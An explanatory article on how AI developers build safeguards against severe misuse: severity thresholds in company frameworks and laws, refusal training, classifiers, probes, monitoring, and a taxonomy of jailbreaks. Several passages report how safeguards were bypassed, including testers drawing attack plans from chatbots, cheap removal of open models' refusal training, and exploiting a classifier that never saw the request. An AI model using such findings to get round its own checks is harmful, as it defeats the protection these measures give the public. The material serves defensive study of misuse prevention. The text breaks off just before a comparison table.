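# AI safeguards that block severe harms while letting milder ones through

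## What it means to block severe harm but not all harm

A safeguard is any measure that makes harmful use of an AI system less likely or less damaging. Developers of advanced AI systems build their strongest safeguards around a few uses that could kill many people or cause very large economic damage. They use weaker safeguards against lesser misuse and accept that some of it will get past them. Harm counts as severe when it is above a stated threshold, which differs between developers and between laws.

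The approach is standard among the largest firms. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and each member firm has published a framework for managing severe risks. According to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), these frameworks set capability thresholds, and a developer adds safeguards once a model reaches a threshold and could enable serious harm without them.

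Three people might ask the same chatbot for very different things. One wants help making a chemical weapon that could kill thousands, another wants a text message that will trick a stranger out of fifty dollars, and a student wants to know why mustard tastes hot. The developer wants the weapon request to fail every time, however the user words it, and uses several defences to stop it. The model will probably decline to write the scam message too, but a stubborn user may get it on the fifth attempt, and the developer will not use its most expensive defences to prevent that. The student should get an answer. Blocking this legitimate question would be a false positive, which is a real risk because the question shares vocabulary with the weapon request. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the same kind of example, permitting recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

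### Narrow by design, leaky in practice

Calling a safeguard "partial" can mean two things. A safeguard is narrow by design when its developer chose not to target milder harms, and it is leaky in practice when it misses some of the requests it was meant to block. For example, a classifier for chemical weapons is working as intended if it lets a scam message through, but it has failed if it lets through a recipe for a weapon.

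Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, has cybersecurity safeguards that are narrow in this sense. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories by risk and lists activities that these safeguards do not cover, including fraud and scams that involve no malware, cheating in games, and general financial crime. These activities are not necessarily permitted, because separate safeguards cover some of them. Anthropic does not consider the others harmful.

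Evidence of leaks comes from people who try to get past the protection. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, covertly tested the four most-used American chatbots by asking for plans for a mass-casualty bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that every chatbot refused at first, but that the investigators got a viable plan from each in under 12 hours. The test used the consumer models of spring 2026, so the result does not apply directly to later ones. Refusal training evidently covered these requests, since every chatbot initially refused, and to that extent the plans are a leak. They may also reflect narrowness, because a classifier trained on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material offers little protection against a plan for a conventional bomb.

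Cisco, which sells security products, tested chatbots on queries about biological weapons. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported attack success rates, the share of attempts to get past a safeguard that produce the forbidden output, of up to 88 percent. This rate does not measure how useful the output would be to someone who meant to act on it, so the same model can have a high rate on simple questions and a low rate on expert ones.

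To judge a claim about an AI system's safety, readers need to distinguish blocking severe harm from blocking all harm. If a chatbot writes a fraudulent email, that doesn't show whether it would block requests for help with weapons. But a developer can't excuse leaked weapons instructions by saying it never promised to stop everything.

### The parts of a safeguard

The first safeguard is to train the model itself to decline dangerous requests. After the model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further on examples of good responses, or on scores that people or other AI systems give its answers. This refusal training adds little to the cost of running a model because it needs no separate system, but users can often talk the model out of refusing. A way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards is called a jailbreak. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a survey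 from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4, notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety work and cut rule-breaking responses by 82 percent, but users jailbroke GPT-4 within 24 hours of its release.

Developers therefore add classifiers, separate and usually smaller AI systems that check incoming requests and outgoing answers and flag or block those in a forbidden category. Checking both helps because a harmless-looking request can lead to a dangerous answer. To build its 2025 version, Anthropic listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, used Claude to generate many example requests and answers of each kind, and trained the classifiers on them. It then tested a Claude model with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, of which 86 percent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 percent succeeded with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percent, which was not statistically significant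 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and running costs rose by 23.7 percent. The 4.4 percent figure applies to that fixed set of prompts, and a person who adapts after failed attempts can succeed more often.

Access limits help with a problem that no classifier can solve by reading text alone. Much technical work is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A defender looking for vulnerabilities to fix may send exactly the same request as an attacker looking for a way to break in. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authority. A developer can learn something about that by vetting its users. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

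These safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Once the developer publishes a model for download, anyone can switch off the filters by changing a few lines of code. Clifford cites a study in which researchers undid the refusal training of several of Meta's Llama models for under $200.

Monitoring comes last, after the system has answered. The developer keeps records of use, searches them for patterns that no single conversation would reveal, and warns, restricts or bans the users concerned. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company adopted a rule requiring it to keep Fable 5 customer data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, even though the rule loses it goodwill with customers. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that in September 2026 the company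 said it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. If the company's account is right, monitoring can catch people whose individual requests resemble ordinary research, though they may already have received some answers by then.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless but which the classifier blocks out of caution. The US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a finding that Anthropic places in this group, though the company had an obvious interest in classifying it as minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one harmful behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours with one technique.

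Testers define "universal" differently, so a developer's statement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak means little until the reader knows which definition it uses. In a two-month contest that Anthropic ran on an early version of its classifiers, a technique counted only if it drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of the 183 participants achieved this in an estimated 3,000-plus hours of effort, although that version also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, counts a technique as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology. A technique that worked on eight questions in ten would pass FAR.AI's test but fail Anthropic's. The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating system, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework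 grades AI jailbreaks* describes it, instead grades scope by degrees, from a technique that works for a single action or target up to one that works, without redesign, across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack.

Universal jailbreaks matter most because severe harm usually takes many correct steps. A petty scam may need only one convincing message, which a single lucky answer can supply. Someone trying to build a weapon capable of mass casualties needs reliable help at many stages, and an error at any of them can end the project. Suppose the attacker needs the model's help at ten steps, and a jailbreak works half the time at each, independently of the others. The chance that it works at all ten on the first try is about one in a thousand. If it works 95 percent of the time at each step, the chance is about 60 percent.

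Real attackers can try again after a failure, so these odds overstate the defender's chances, but each retry takes time and gives monitoring another chance to catch them. Anthropic's public contest in February 2025 showed a similar pattern. Of the 339 people who got past the first of eight forbidden questions, four got past all eight, and the company judged that only one of those four had used a truly universal technique.

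The argument that severe harm requires help with many steps has limits. A narrow jailbreak may be enough for an expert who can already do nine steps out of ten. In cybersecurity, one answer can be dangerous by itself. Under Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software can raise the rating even if the technique that exposed it is narrow or unreliable. Attackers can also combine several narrow techniques into something broader. Breadth is a good first guide to how much a jailbreak matters, but evaluators also need to look at what the jailbreak produced.

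### Why developers accept imperfect protection

No developer has shown that a model can resist every jailbreak. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that researchers had described similar attacks more than ten years earlier, and that it still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production. By June 2026 it was calling full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view because it sells models, but outside testing supports it. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000, but warned that this did not certify the models as safe. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

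Anthropic therefore had a more modest aim for Fable 5, which was to ensure that any jailbreak would either be narrow or take a lot of resources to produce. It relied on monitoring to detect and shut down the jailbreaks that succeeded. On this view, a safeguard works if it makes severe misuse slow, resource-intensive and visible, even though such misuse remains possible.

A developer could instead block a whole subject. Anthropic nearly did this in biology when it launched Fable 5, blocking almost all biology queries and sending them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains the drawbacks of a permanent block. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. A block wide enough to cover all dangerous biology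 would also stop that research and turn away patients trying to understand their laboratory results. Two months after launch, Anthropic narrowed the block, and in its own tests the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85 percent. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design were still sent to that model.

Broad blocking also affected outside users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 percent to 55.56 percent, though the size of the drop depends partly on how testers count the questions the safeguards diverted. An IBM security researcher quoted by SC Media complained that the model would reject even an innocuous task such as reading a blog post. With the next version, in September 2026, Anthropic began to let the public use the model to find software vulnerabilities,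 but still blocked the development of code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that this change reduced cyber interventions per session by around 60 percent for users of its coding tool.

Whether a developer should release a dangerous model at all is a separate question. Besides accepting imperfect safeguards or blocking whole subjects, Clifford suggests a third option, which is to keep a sufficiently dangerous model off the market until better safeguards exist. He argues that even a low failure rate is too high for a powerful enough model, because a single case of misuse, such as a biological weapon, could be catastrophic. Anthropic replies that, for biology, waiting would have delayed the model's benefits to everyone by weeks or months, and that a very broad block allowed it to release the model while it worked on a finer one. The disagreement depends on how much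 danger remains with the block in place. Early release is reasonable if the classifier stops nearly all serious attempts, even if it frustrates biologists for a few months, but waiting looks better if a capable attacker can get through in an afternoon.

Developers also cannot excuse weak safeguards on the grounds that perfect ones are impossible. In the same tests, FAR.AI needed only $58 to develop an attack that drew harmful information from xAI's Grok 4.5 in every domain it tested. It judged that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. An attacker whom one model refuses can try another, so how well the strongest safeguards protect the public depends partly on the least protected model of comparable ability.

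## How severe harm is told apart from milder harm

Developers that reserve their strongest safeguards for severe harm use three tests to decide which uses of a model those safeguards should cover. They ask how many people a misuse could kill or how much money it could cost, how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do, and whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders. A request for working instructions for a nerve agent would probably meet all three. Many requests in biology and computer security meet only one or two, so the chance of an answer depends on which test the developer weighs most heavily.

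### Deaths and dollars

The size of the worst plausible outcome is the easiest test to state. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide which capabilities need special safeguards, defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The original version from late 2023, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same dollar threshold but gave the number of deaths only as "many individuals".

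Lawmakers have chosen far lower figures. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most advanced models to explain how they manage catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison of the two acts, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed the final version in March 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the amendment aligned some key definitions with California's, and the definition of catastrophic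 risk it quotes uses California's figures.

Developers can follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code covers four kinds of "systemic risk": cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. The developer sets its own levels of acceptable risk for each, and the code gives no numerical threshold for severe harm.

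| Policy or law | Deaths and injuries | Money | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Company policy of April 2025; OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss in one incident | In force |
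| New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss in one incident | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU code of practice | No figure | No figure | Voluntary code with four named categories of risk |

OpenAI's threshold for financial damage is at least a hundred times the one in the two state laws. An attack that killed 300 people would count as catastrophic under the California and New York laws but not as severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The British government's thresholds are in between. Its National Risk Register, a list of emergencies the country should prepare for, classes an event as catastrophic at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes.

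OpenAI handles the mismatch by keeping two documents. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet the Californian and European rules, and uses the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion there. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still its foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI says it set the Preparedness Framework's bar higher so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many lesser harms.

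These definitions may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI no longer thinks the Preparedness Framework fits the systems it is building. OpenAI was still using the framework two weeks later, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the highest threshold for cybersecurity.

Developers consider how many people could die when they choose which subjects to guard, because a classifier cannot estimate that from a request. In the process the Frontier Model Forum describes, analysts start with a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and work back through the steps an attacker would need to complete. They look for the steps where an AI system could make a real difference, then describe what a model would have to be able to do to help. This description becomes the capability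 threshold at which the developer must add safeguards.

The phrase "single incident" narrows both state laws considerably. A fraud ring that took $1,000 from each of a million people would cause $1 billion in damage, but a court might well count each fraud as a separate incident.

### What the model adds

OpenAI considers more than the severity of a possible harm when deciding which risks belong in its top tier. In 2025, despite the scale of harm nuclear weapons could cause, it moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its main categories and into a group of risks that it researches but does not formally track. It explained that building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment, that much of the expertise is classified, and that the company cannot study the subject fully without access to classified work. OpenAI still builds safeguards against dangerous questions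 about nuclear weapons.

A capability must meet five criteria in the Preparedness Framework to enter that tier. The model must have a plausible route to causing severe harm, the capability must be measurable, and the harm must exceed the size threshold. The harm must also be "net new", meaning the attacker could not have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The Frontier Model Forum gives a similar list for its members as a whole but does not require the capability to be measurable.

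"Net new" is a test of capability gain, also called uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a system than with the tools already available. A chatbot that lists the symptoms of anthrax provides almost no uplift, even though the subject is frightening, because any medical encyclopaedia has the same list. It would provide uplift if it could work out why a beginner's laboratory procedure had failed and tell them how to fix it, which used to require an experienced colleague. OpenAI treats accurate troubleshooting of this kind as a sign that a model has become more dangerous.

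OpenAI applies the test at two levels. A model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of engineering a biological threat without human involvement once connected to laboratory equipment. High models need strong safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development because they could do damage even if never released.

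Anthropic divides chemical and biological weapons in much the same way. CB-1 covers the risk that a model will give people with basic technical training the help they need to make and use a known weapon. CB-2 covers the risk that a more capable group could use a model to produce a novel weapon worse than existing ones. A model can reach CB-1 without reaching CB-2, since explaining established methods to a beginner is easier than advancing the science.

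Known and novel weapons create different problems for a classifier. Specialists can list the agents and methods involved in known weapons in advance, so the developer knows roughly what to look for. They can't do this for a weapon that doesn't exist yet, and questions relevant to one may look much like advanced research in virology or toxicology. A safeguard against novel weapons will therefore probably block more legitimate scientists.

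Capability gain is hard to measure. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' cyber policies refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help without agreeing on what these words require. Two firms could therefore see the same test results and disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI deals with some of this uncertainty by testing versions of its models that almost never refuse, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability. It has also sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

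The policies also focus on unskilled attackers. Almost all the cyber thresholds concern a model that helps a low-skilled person get closer to expert level, and the Forum acknowledges that its members say little about skilled and well-funded groups. These groups may gain less from a chatbot, but they could do more damage with what they gain.

#### Which tools count as existing

Capability gain also depends on what a model is compared with. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, before chatbots were widely available. Other companies update their baseline as new tools appear. In a 2025 Frontier Model Forum survey of its members, Microsoft said it compared a new model with whatever tools were currently available, including models anyone could download, and Meta said it included other companies' most advanced models.

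A moving baseline lets a developer stop guarding information that everyone already has. It also allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose ten companies each release a model slightly more helpful to a weapon-maker than the last. None adds much to what was already available, so none crosses the threshold, but the tenth model may be far more dangerous than anything that existed before the first. A fixed baseline prevents this, though a careful developer must then refuse help that anyone can get from a less careful competitor.

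OpenAI's policy is a compromise that keeps the 2021 baseline but lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The condition on overall risk leaves a lot to the company's judgement, because a developer under commercial pressure can usually argue that its contribution is small.

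The fixed baseline seems better for biological weapons. A single successful attack could kill a very large number of people, and a model's help can still be harmful even if another model offers similar help. The case for a moving baseline is stronger in computer security, where the same tools help defenders repair their systems.

### Attackers and defenders

Computer security needs its own test because much of the work is dual use. A safeguard that blocked every capability an attacker might use would also deny those capabilities to the people who protect hospitals and banks. Developers therefore ask whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more.

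Anthropic used this test when it published four categories of cyber request for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. The prohibited category contains activities that are far more useful to attackers than to defenders, such as writing ransomware (which locks a victim's files until they pay) and sabotaging a power or water system through its computers. Anthropic intends its classifiers to block all such requests, whoever makes them.

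The balance of benefit doesn't fully explain what is in this category. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the listed techniques, such as evading security software to check whether it works. Anthropic still prohibits these techniques because they could do great harm and often appear in real attacks.

High-risk dual use covers work that imitates an attack but is also part of a security professional's ordinary job. A company may hire someone to try to break into its network (penetration testing), or ask an engineer to prove that a flaw is serious by writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. A classifier can't tell who has permission for such work, so Anthropic planned to block this category for Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

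Low-risk dual use covers activities that tend to help defenders more than attackers, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or, for research, testing the encryption protocols that protect web traffic. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, though it still blocks a large fraction of them as part of its safety margin.

Benign requests include fixing a known flaw, analysing a system's logs for signs of an intrusion, and taking apart malicious software to learn how it works. Writing or improving malicious software, however, is prohibited. Anthropic doesn't intend to block benign requests and regards any such block as a probable false positive.

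#### Why finding vulnerabilities falls on both sides

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use. Anthropic classifies a search for vulnerabilities by how hard the flaw is to find. The search is low-risk if other widely available models or tools could find the flaw. Otherwise it is high-risk, and Anthropic aims to block it.

The distinction depends on how much capability the model adds and whether that helps attackers or defenders more. Once several public models can find a flaw, attackers can find it without Fable 5, so blocking the search mainly hurts the people who would have fixed it. Anthropic cites a long-standing view among security researchers, which it says the US government shares, that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. But if only Fable 5 could find a flaw, an attacker who learned of it could exploit it while nobody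 else knew it existed, and defenders would have no reason to look for it.

This line moves as other models improve. A search that counted as high-risk in July could become low-risk by December if competitors released equally good models, even though Fable 5 had not changed. Anthropic uses the same idea when it rates the severity of jailbreaks.

The rule is also hard to apply to individual requests. A programmer who asks a model to check some code for flaws will send the same words whether the code contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a leading expert would notice, and nobody knows which it is until someone finds it. A classifier can use context, such as whether the code belongs to a widely used operating system, but its prediction is still uncertain, and blocking the uncertain cases also blocks ordinary programmers.

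Anthropic's boundary for Fable 5.1, between finding flaws and writing exploits, is probably easier to enforce, since a request to find a flaw usually looks different from a request to exploit it. The drawback is that the model may now find serious flaws for attackers, though they would have to write the exploit themselves or get it elsewhere.

#### What the cyber classifiers leave out

Fraud and scams that involve no malicious software fall outside all four categories, so two very similar messages can fall on different sides of the boundary. An email that tricks an employee into opening a file containing malicious software is in the prohibited category. An email that persuades the employee to transfer money, with no malicious software involved, is outside the scope of the cyber classifiers, even though the victim might lose more from the transfer. Anthropic defined this boundary by technical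 subject, which makes the classifiers easier to build but doesn't track how much people suffer.

Not every company excludes fraud from the most serious cyber risks. Meta's policy includes widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams among its severe cyber outcomes, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

### The argument for saving strong restrictions for severe harm

Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, offer a general argument for treating harms differently. Writing for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, they divide misuse into three stages at which someone could intervene. With fake sexual images of real people, for example, a developer can stop its image generator from producing sexual material. If the images get made anyway, a social network can find them and prevent people from sharing them. After that, the developer can ban the person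 responsible, and a court can punish them.

Early intervention tends to hinder more legitimate use than later intervention. A developer that forbade its chatbot to write anything about violence would prevent some harmful text, but it would also block requests from novelists and people analysing war films. Punishing someone who has used a chatbot to threaten a neighbour does not restrict those uses. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and conclude that developers and governments should prefer later interventions where those are good enough.

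They think that restrictions on what a model will do are most warranted when some or all of three conditions hold: the potential harm is especially large, later interventions would not work well by themselves, and the developer can restrict the dangerous capability without blocking much else. Biological weapons clearly meet the first condition. They also meet the second, because arresting the person who released a pathogen does not stop it spreading. It is less certain that a developer can block dangerous biology without obstructing ordinary biology, since Anthropic's early restrictions on Fable 5 caught a great deal of legitimate science.

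A scam email, by contrast, usually causes each victim a limited loss, and a bank may be able to stop the payment or return the money. Requests to write scam emails are also hard to tell apart from legitimate ones, because a message asking a customer to settle an overdue bill may be fraudulent or honest. A classifier strict enough to stop most scams would probably block a lot of ordinary business correspondence. The argument against strong restrictions on fraud therefore rests both on the smaller harm and on how hard fraud is to target.

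Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel (2025), in *Protecting society from AI misuse*, argue that society will also need new restrictions on the other things an attacker requires. They give the example of screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could prevent someone from acquiring the materials to act on dangerous advice. Good screening outside AI companies would reduce how much a developer's own classifier has to achieve.

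### The objection from everyday harms

Critics can object that this approach puts possible future victims ahead of present ones. People are already losing money to scams and finding fake sexual images of themselves online, while a pandemic caused with the help of AI is still a forecast. OpenAI accepts that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. If a company spends its best engineering on those safeguards, people already being harmed with the help of its products may reasonably ask why protecting them is a lower priority.

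In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because persuasion did not meet the criteria for severe harm. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) highlighted the company's decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Fortune reported that some safety experts praised the wider update for its clearer risk categories, while others voiced concern.

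The usual reply is that other measures suit everyday harms better. OpenAI argued that many problems with AI persuasion need solutions across society. It continued to forbid using its products for political manipulation, investigated influence operations, and supported legislation on labelling the origin of online content. Governments have also concentrated on everyday harms. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most state AI laws and proposals in the United States focus on matters such as bias and discrimination, and a law aimed at catastrophe is the exception.

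This reply is fairly convincing for ordinary fraud. Banks are often better placed to prevent the loss because they can see a suspicious payment, which a chatbot's developer usually can't. Criminals also wrote persuasive scam messages long before chatbots existed, so refusing to write one more may achieve little. The reply is weaker for large-scale fraud. If a model could hold long, convincing conversations with thousands of victims at once, banks and police might not keep up, which is presumably why Meta lists fraud at scale among its severe outcomes.

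Fake sexual images are a harder case. A social network can remove an image, but by then other people may have copied it and the victim has already suffered, so later interventions work badly. The developer of an image generator can block sexual pictures of real people with little effect on legitimate users. Two of Anderljung and Hazell's three conditions therefore hold even though nobody dies, and their argument supports a strong restriction. A developer who refused to impose one because the harm was below its severity threshold would be misusing that argument.

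Other laws also don't guarantee that the milder harms a safeguard lets through will be dealt with. A law against discrimination doesn't compensate someone who lost their savings to a scammer abroad, and a law may go unenforced. A developer who leaves a harm to other institutions should be able to name the institution and give some evidence that it handles the harm adequately.

OpenAI has not yet done this for manipulation. The EU code treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, so the company had to include it in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In that document, OpenAI repeated that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing beforehand. It also acknowledged that it was still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk, 13 months after removing persuasion from the Preparedness Framework.

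## How a classifier is tuned to miss few severe requests

After choosing which subjects to guard, a developer has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. A strict threshold catches nearly every dangerous request but also blocks many harmless ones, and loosening it to spare ordinary users lets more dangerous requests through. A more accurate classifier eases this trade-off but doesn't remove it, so the developer has to improve accuracy as well as choose the threshold. Anthropic described both tasks in detail in its January 2025 and January 2026 papers on Constitutional Classifiers.

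### From written rules to two filters

Anthropic writes its rules for permitted and forbidden content in plain language and calls them a constitution. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list included acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The permitted list included high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Anthropic considers the permitted list essential for limiting needless refusals. A classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might learn to block all chemistry.

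Anthropic generated training examples from the rules using a model without refusal training, because a model that refuses dangerous requests can't supply examples of dangerous answers. It translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier would recognise the same content in many forms. It also used a model to generate new attacks, and added many harmless requests from outside contractors. If a new threat appears, the company can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

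The 2025 system had two classifiers. The input classifier checked the whole request before Claude answered. The output classifier checked the answer as Claude generated it. At each token (a word or part of a word), it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and it stopped the answer as soon as this estimate passed a threshold. Users could therefore read an answer as it appeared instead of waiting for a check at the end. But a false alarm at any token would cut off a harmless answer, and a long answer contains thousands of tokens.

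Anthropic chose the thresholds for the two classifiers together. It tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the limits allowed the classifiers to block at most 5 percent of single requests and to raise the refusal rate in longer conversations by at most half a percentage point.

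### What the 2025 tests found

Participants in the two-month contest spent more than 3,000 hours attacking Anthropic's prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's Claude.ai chatbot, too much for any company to sell it as a product. The contest showed that classifiers could resist determined people if the developer was willing to refuse many ordinary requests.

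The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten forbidden questions across all their attempts. Anthropic thought this overstated the danger, because its automatic grader gave high scores to long answers that contained a lot of general technical material but little that would help build a weapon. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software bug that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged an answer.

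Anthropic then built a more practical version with a longer list of permitted content, more varied training examples and new thresholds. In automated tests, this version cut jailbreak success from 86 percent to 4.4 percent and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, but it covered only chemical weapons. When Anthropic applied the same method to rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, the system refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. Chemistry questions were also refused more often than average.

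These results come from different versions of the system, so neither shows that a single version resisted thousands of hours of human attack while causing ordinary users little trouble.

People tested the system again in the public challenge of February 2025, which produced one universal jailbreak. No one got past all eight questions in the first five of the seven days. Anthropic estimated that the participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, and it paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

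Anthropic points to two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. Its grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix any weakness. But a real attacker might have more than a week, and wouldn't report the jailbreak afterwards.

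### Judging the request and the answer together

The two filters of 2025 shared a weakness. The output classifier never received the request, so it could miss an answer that looked harmless by itself but was dangerous as a reply to that request. Anthropic found that testers could exploit this weakness.

Jailbreaks of this kind tend to make the model less competent. In one test, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly without a jailbreak, 49 percent with one jailbreak, and 32.3 percent with another. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore receive bad advice. Anthropic didn't find this very reassuring, since the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that someone could find one that weakens the model less.

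Anthropic replaced its two separate filters with an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then judges the answer in the context of that request as the model generates it. Testers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against this design, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older one. Anthropic counted a vulnerability as high-risk if one technique got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The exchange classifier needed 50 percent more computation than the two filters.

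#### A cheap check before a costly one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes compute. Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front, which passed anything suspicious, about 10 percent of traffic, to the larger one. The small classifier could be oversensitive because a false alarm led only to a second check, which the user never noticed. This two-stage design, newer models and more efficient software together cut the compute needed for the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4.

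The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one, but it ran on everything, so it accounted for about 77 percent of the remaining cost. To save more, Anthropic needed a first check that cost almost nothing.

#### Probes on the model's internal signals

At each step of generating text, a language model computes a large set of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how likely the exchange is to be harmful. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe needs little extra computation. In an example based on Google's open Gemma models, Anthropic calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

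With a formula this simple, a single odd word can make the score spike. Anthropic therefore trained the probe on its average score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one spike would not be enough to flag an exchange.

Another problem was that each training label applies to a whole exchange, but a dangerous answer may begin with sentences that could equally well open a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 percent estimate of harm for such an opening, even though nothing in it is dangerous yet. Anthropic changed the training to give the most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe could then treat the opening as harmless without a penalty, but it was still penalized heavily for a confident false alarm.

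Probes also make different mistakes than separate classifiers do. Anthropic found that the scores of a probe and a classifier agreed less closely than those of two classifiers, so combining a probe with a classifier caught more jailbreaks than combining two classifiers. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines the outcome. SC Media reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5 have the same two stages.

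#### How much better the new system is

Anthropic ran the final system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which normally means recording what a system would block without actually blocking it. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent. The 2026 paper compares four designs:

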